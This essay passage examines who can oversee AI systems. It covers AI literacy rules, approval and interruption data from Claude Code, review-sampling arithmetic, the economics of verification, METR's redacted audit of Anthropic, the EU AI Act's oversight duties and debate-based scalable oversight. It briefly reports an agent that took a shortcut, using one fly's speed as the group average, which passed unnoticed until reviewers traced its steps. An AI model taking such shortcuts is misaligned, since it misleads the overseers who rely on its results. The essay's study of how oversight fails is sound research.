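Singapore is trying to narrow the gap by expanding both access to AI tools and training. The Straits Times reports that eligible citizens can get premium AI tools free for up to six months, and that lower-income workers can get larger training allowances. The subscriptions remove one cost, and the allowances make it easier to take time to learn. But neither gives a delivery rider a use for AI at work. People already enthusiastic about AI may also be the first to claim the free subscriptions, which could widen the gap instead.

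The European Union relies more on employers. Article 4 of its AI Act requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to support AI literacy among their staff. Regulation 2026/1744 amended this duty on 27 July 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. AI Campus' *AI Omnibus recalibrates Article 4* (2026) explains that organisations must still take measures to develop the AI literacy of employees and others who act on their behalf, but no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level.

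This makes the rule easier to follow but probably less useful for narrowing the skill gap. A firm might now comply by offering everyone the same short course, even if the least skilled staff learned little from it. The duty also doesn't cover people who are unemployed or whose employers don't use AI, who have the least chance to practise. It could still help workers who hold back because they think they need training, as many of the Danish women did.

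### From one generation to the next

Researchers have documented that AI use differs by gender, education, earnings and country, and that people use AI more when their employers support it. The evidence on school rules is thinner. The idea that parents pass on AI skill, or that professional networks keep it within a group, is mostly inferred from older work, such as van Dijk's and Tilly's, which was not about AI.

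Researchers can't yet track AI skill across generations. A child who started school when ChatGPT came out is about ten now, so researchers won't be able to compare her career with her parents' until the 2040s. They could find out much sooner whether the children of skilled users direct and check AI better than classmates with the same devices and equally educated parents.

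## Who will be able to oversee AI systems?

If people learn to check AI mainly through the jobs, schools and families they happen to have, the effects will reach beyond their own careers, because companies and governments also need people who can check AI systems and correct or stop them. This oversight capacity includes access, time and authority as well as verification skill. An excellent accountant can't find an agent's mistake in a ledger her employer won't let her open, and she may well miss one in the last of 400 invoices on a Friday afternoon. Even if she finds the mistake, she may not have the authority to stop the payment.

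### Four kinds of overseer

| Overseer | Skill | Time | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person checking their own agent | Knowledge of the task and of how agents fail | Minutes or hours per job | The output and a record of the agent's steps | Power to stop the agent or discard its work |
| An employee responsible for a firm's system | Knowledge of the work, the system and the people it affects | Paid hours that grow with the number of cases | Logs, past errors and complaints | Power to overrule or suspend the system |
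| An outside auditor or regulator | Ability to design tests and spot weak arguments | Weeks or months | Internal data, staff and unreleased models | Right to publish findings and, for a regulator, to order changes |
| The public | Ability to judge whose claims to trust | Occasional attention | Published findings and reasons for decisions | Votes, lawsuits, complaints and choice of products |

Individual users can usually discard an agent's work, but they have difficulty seeing what is wrong with it. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed,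 so the answer passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

Someone who didn't know the laboratory's methods could have read the same record and noticed nothing. Reading such records also takes time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour.

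An employee in charge of a firm's system faces this problem many times a day, and often has less freedom to act on what she finds. If a bank judges her by how many loan applications she clears, stopping to question the software counts against her. Passi and Singh warn that such people can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. They also found that the makers of agents tend to provide ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, but don't give users a clear account of what the agent has done. Without that account, users may not be able to tell when to intervene.

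### Approving less, interrupting more

The best data on how people supervise their own agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studied Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, such as editing a file. Users can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent while it works.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
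|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

The newer users in the first row had completed fewer than 50 sessions and the experienced ones about 750. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which beginners approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore advises governments not to require human approval for every action.

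Supervising an AI without approving every step could well be better supervision, because approval can become a reflex. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 93%. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful user would also approve 93% of the proposed actions if that many were fine. But a person who has clicked "yes" fifty times in an hour is probably reading less closely than she did at the start.

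Growing trust would explain the figures about as well. Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching a mistake. Users were supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they add context or correct Claude in only about 3 of every 100 turns. New users can also refuse an action before it happens, so interrupting less often doesn't mean they have less control.

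The averages also don't show that the same experienced users both approve actions automatically and interrupt often. Half of them might approve everything without looking, while the other half watch closely and interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may just come from people changing a default setting they dislike.

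Users may be right to trust AI systems more as the systems improve. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. More worryingly, in agents that other companies build on Claude, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are likely to be harder to find. Both percentages are upper limits because the automated classification sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

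Researchers could test whether people are supervising AI or just trusting it by planting known errors in the work of new and experienced users and counting how many each group catches. Anthropic's data doesn't measure the mistakes that people missed. Software is unusually easy to oversee, as Anthropic acknowledges, because users can run the code. A lawyer who stopped approving each step of an agent's research would have no equally easy way to check it.

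### Checking a tenth of the output

A company whose agents produce thousands of documents a day can't have people read them all. If its reviewers look at a random sample, the share of errors they catch is:

*C* = *v* × *q*

Here *v* is the share of outputs they see, and *q* is the share of errors they catch among those outputs.

| Outputs reviewed | Errors caught in those outputs | Share of all errors caught |
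|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 20% | 80% | 16% |
| 5% | 90% | 4.5% |

Training reviewers to detect 90% of the errors in the outputs they check, up from 80%, raises the share of all errors caught by one percentage point, while reviewing twice as many outputs raises it by eight. In the last row, a company trains its reviewers and then doubles its agents' output without hiring anyone, so it catches a smaller share of errors than it did before the training. Lack of access has the same effect as lack of time. If a software supplier lets the company see only a twentieth of the records, even perfect reviewers will miss 95% of the errors.

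Skill matters more if it helps reviewers decide where to look. Suppose half of all errors occur in a tenth of the documents, such as contracts with foreign suppliers, and the reviewers know which tenth. If they check only those documents and detect 80% of the errors in them, they will catch 40% of all errors. Checking a random tenth with the same detection rate would catch about 8%.

Random checks are also much better at revealing a recurring fault than at stopping individual errors. If one fault causes 50 errors and reviewers have an 8% chance of catching each, the chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.92⁵⁰, or about 98%. Someone with the authority to change the system can then fix the cause. But this calculation assumes that the chances of catching each error are independent. If nobody on the team knows enough to recognise the fault, they will miss all 50, and a larger sample won't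 help.

### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the whole economy is heading for this kind of limit. As AI makes it cheap to produce work, the scarce input becomes people's capacity to verify it. In their model, the cost of checking a task is:

*cost* = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *w* is the checker's wage, *S* is her experience, and *t* is how long it takes for the result to become known. A programmer learns about some errors in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was a good investment. Experience shortens the wait because an expert can often foresee the outcome, but experts also charge more. An expert who needs a quarter of a novice's time and earns five times the wage costs 25% more per check.

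Firms in the model automate a task when AI can do it for less than a worker's wage. They can afford to check the AI's work only if checking costs less than a limit based on the task's value. If AI can cheaply do 60% of all tasks and people can affordably check 45%, then at least 15% are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm may still automate those tasks if it keeps the savings and other people bear much of the cost of the mistakes.

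Catalini and colleagues expect income to shift towards people who can verify AI's work and take responsibility for it. They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which an expert's corrections to an AI system can be used to train a system that makes her less necessary. She can't prevent this by refusing the job, since another expert will probably take it. Verification could therefore pay very well without giving the same people lasting high status.

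The model is theoretical, and its conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that human time limits checking more than it limits production. That assumption is more convincing for work such as business strategy than for code and formal proofs, where tests and proof checkers can reduce the time people spend checking.

### Fewer juniors now, fewer experts later

Experts also have to come from somewhere. Catalini and colleagues treat expertise as a stock that people build through study and practice and gradually lose. In a version where study and practice count equally, the amount a person gains each year is:

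*gain* = *k* × √(*E* × (*P* + *σQ*))

*E* is time spent studying, *P* is time spent doing routine work, and *Q* is time spent on simulated work. *k* is a constant, and *σ* measures how much people learn from an hour of simulated work compared with an hour of real work.

Suppose a trainee auditor does 20 hours of routine work a week, and AI takes over 15 of them. Her practice falls to a quarter, which halves her yearly gain in expertise and eventually halves the level she can maintain. She would need four times as much study to make up the difference. Alternatively, if simulation teaches half as much per hour as real work, she could do 30 hours of it a week, twice the time that AI saved.

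Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". The fall in junior hiring in the United States is consistent with it, but the Danish payroll data suggest that AI adoption explains little or none of a similar fall in Denmark. The equation also leaves out anything a junior might learn by checking AI's work, which could be a lot if she has to explain each error she finds, but almost nothing if she only clicks "approve".

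A shortage of experts would take years to appear, because today's senior staff learned their jobs before AI could do the routine work. Individual employers have little reason to prevent it, because a firm that pays to train junior staff may lose them to a competitor that didn't.

Catalini and colleagues are hopeful that AI can generate simulations that teach better than much of today's training does. But they also describe a shift from earning while learning to paying to practise, which would change who can become an expert. An accounting firm pays its juniors while they learn, but a trainee who practises unpaid on a simulator needs savings or parents who can support her. Unless employers or governments cover the cost, families could end up passing on the ability to oversee AI, even if nobody means to keep others out.

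### What METR saw and what it could publish

Expert outside auditors can still lack evidence. In autumn 2026 the evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

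METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate from Anthropic's own benchmark index was 1.9 times, but other reasonable choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can check only part of its reasoning. METR explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on the missing material. But much of that material had several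 plausible interpretations, so equally skilled readers might interpret it differently if they could see it.

For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August, and this access let it disagree with the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

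Expertise mattered too. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey about model use, and many readers would not have noticed that the survey's sample size and questions made it weak evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

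### Laws that require a competent human

Legislators can require companies to give overseers some of what they lack. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This is more demanding than the Act's general duty on AI literacy because it concerns the people in charge of particular systems. But it doesn't limit how many cases one person may oversee, so the rule is weakest at ensuring that overseers have enough time.

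These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the date for one large group of high-risk systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. COBALT lists recruitment, credit checks, education, law enforcement and border control among the uses in this group. For AI built into products such as medical devices, lifts and vehicles, the date is 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the rules because the technical standards and official guidance that companies need are still unfinished. The delay gives employers more time to train overseers, but job applicants rejected by AI systems will wait sixteen months longer for this protection.

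Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, though the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. He also objects that the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can point to the human in charge instead of defending its decision to use the algorithm. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that oversight fails partly because overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review.

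The EU's requirement that overseers have competence and authority partly answers this criticism. But an employer could try to satisfy it with a course and a certificate, without measuring how many errors its overseers catch. Green would make government agencies justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. For example, if a city wanted AI to flag benefit fraud, it might have to test caseworkers on realistic caseloads. If they caught only 8% of the wrongful accusations, residents could reject the plan.

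This seems a better rule than just placing a person in the process, though a public review takes time and residents may need experts to explain the test. An accurate system with weak oversight might still do less harm than the unaided human decisions it replaces, so the review should compare the two.

### Helping non-experts to judge

Oversight would depend less on a small group of experts if AI could help non-experts judge AI systems' answers well. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one way to do this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than either picks the winner. Suppose a tenant wants to know whether her landlord can keep her deposit. One system quotes a clause in the lease that allows it, and the other quotes an exception thirty pages later. She might never have found the exception herself,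 but she can understand it once she sees it.

Early experiments were promising. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they could not read. People answered 88% correctly after following a debate between language models that had the stories, compared with 60% without help. Some of that gain must come from learning what was in the story. Julian Michael and colleagues had made a stricter comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), with people as the debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time when two experts debated, and 74% when they heard from a single expert who might be defending the wrong answer.

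A judge who hasn't seen a story can fill that gap in information by reading quotations from it, but a gap in expertise is harder to close. A judge who can't follow either debater's algebra, for example, may choose the more confident one. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker language models as judges of stronger ones. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics.

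The size of the gap between overseer and system also matters. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often AI overseers, helped by intermediate systems, would succeed against a system rated 400 Elo points higher. In chess, which uses the same rating system, a player with that lead is expected to score about ten points out of eleven. Even with this help, overseers would succeed about 52% of the time in a debating game and only about 10% in a game of finding a flaw planted in code.

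The language models in these experiments are now well behind the best, and newer ones may argue more clearly or mislead more skilfully. Debaters built in similar ways may also share blind spots, a risk that Catalini and colleagues warn about for AI checkers in general. If neither debater points out an error, the judge never hears about it. Debate could still let a caseworker handle disputes that now need a lawyer, but experts would have to measure how often judges get the answer wrong by testing them on questions with known answers.

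### A skilled minority or accountable institutions?

Unequal skill in checking AI systems need not be dangerous if the people who have it are accountable to everyone else. Very few people can tell whether a bridge is safe, so almost everyone relies on engineers, inspectors and courts, and this has not made bridge inspectors a dominant social class. The danger is greater if most of the people who can check AI systems work for the companies whose systems need checking, and if those companies also decide what outsiders may see.

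I think delegating oversight to institutions is more realistic than hoping that everyone will learn to check AI agents. The public would then have to judge an auditor, which is easier than judging a model. A reader of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) can't redo METR's calculations, but she can find out that METR took no payment, disclosed the redactions, and disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold. These facts don't prove that METR's estimate is right, but they give her better grounds for trust than the company's word would.

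METR's access also depended on Anthropic's agreement, and a company that dislikes an audit can decline the next one. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence would not need the company's consent, and could examine trade secrets without publishing them. It would still need staff who understood the evidence. If AI companies pay such people far more than governments do, the regulator may be unable to hire the staff it needs to use its access.

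Institutions staffed only by specialists will miss some errors that other people can see. A woman who loses her housing benefit may know nothing about AI, but she knows she never had the second job listed in her file. A right to see that file and have someone correct it would make her a useful overseer. If the agency also compared complaints, it might find that the same mistake had ended hundreds of other people's benefits.
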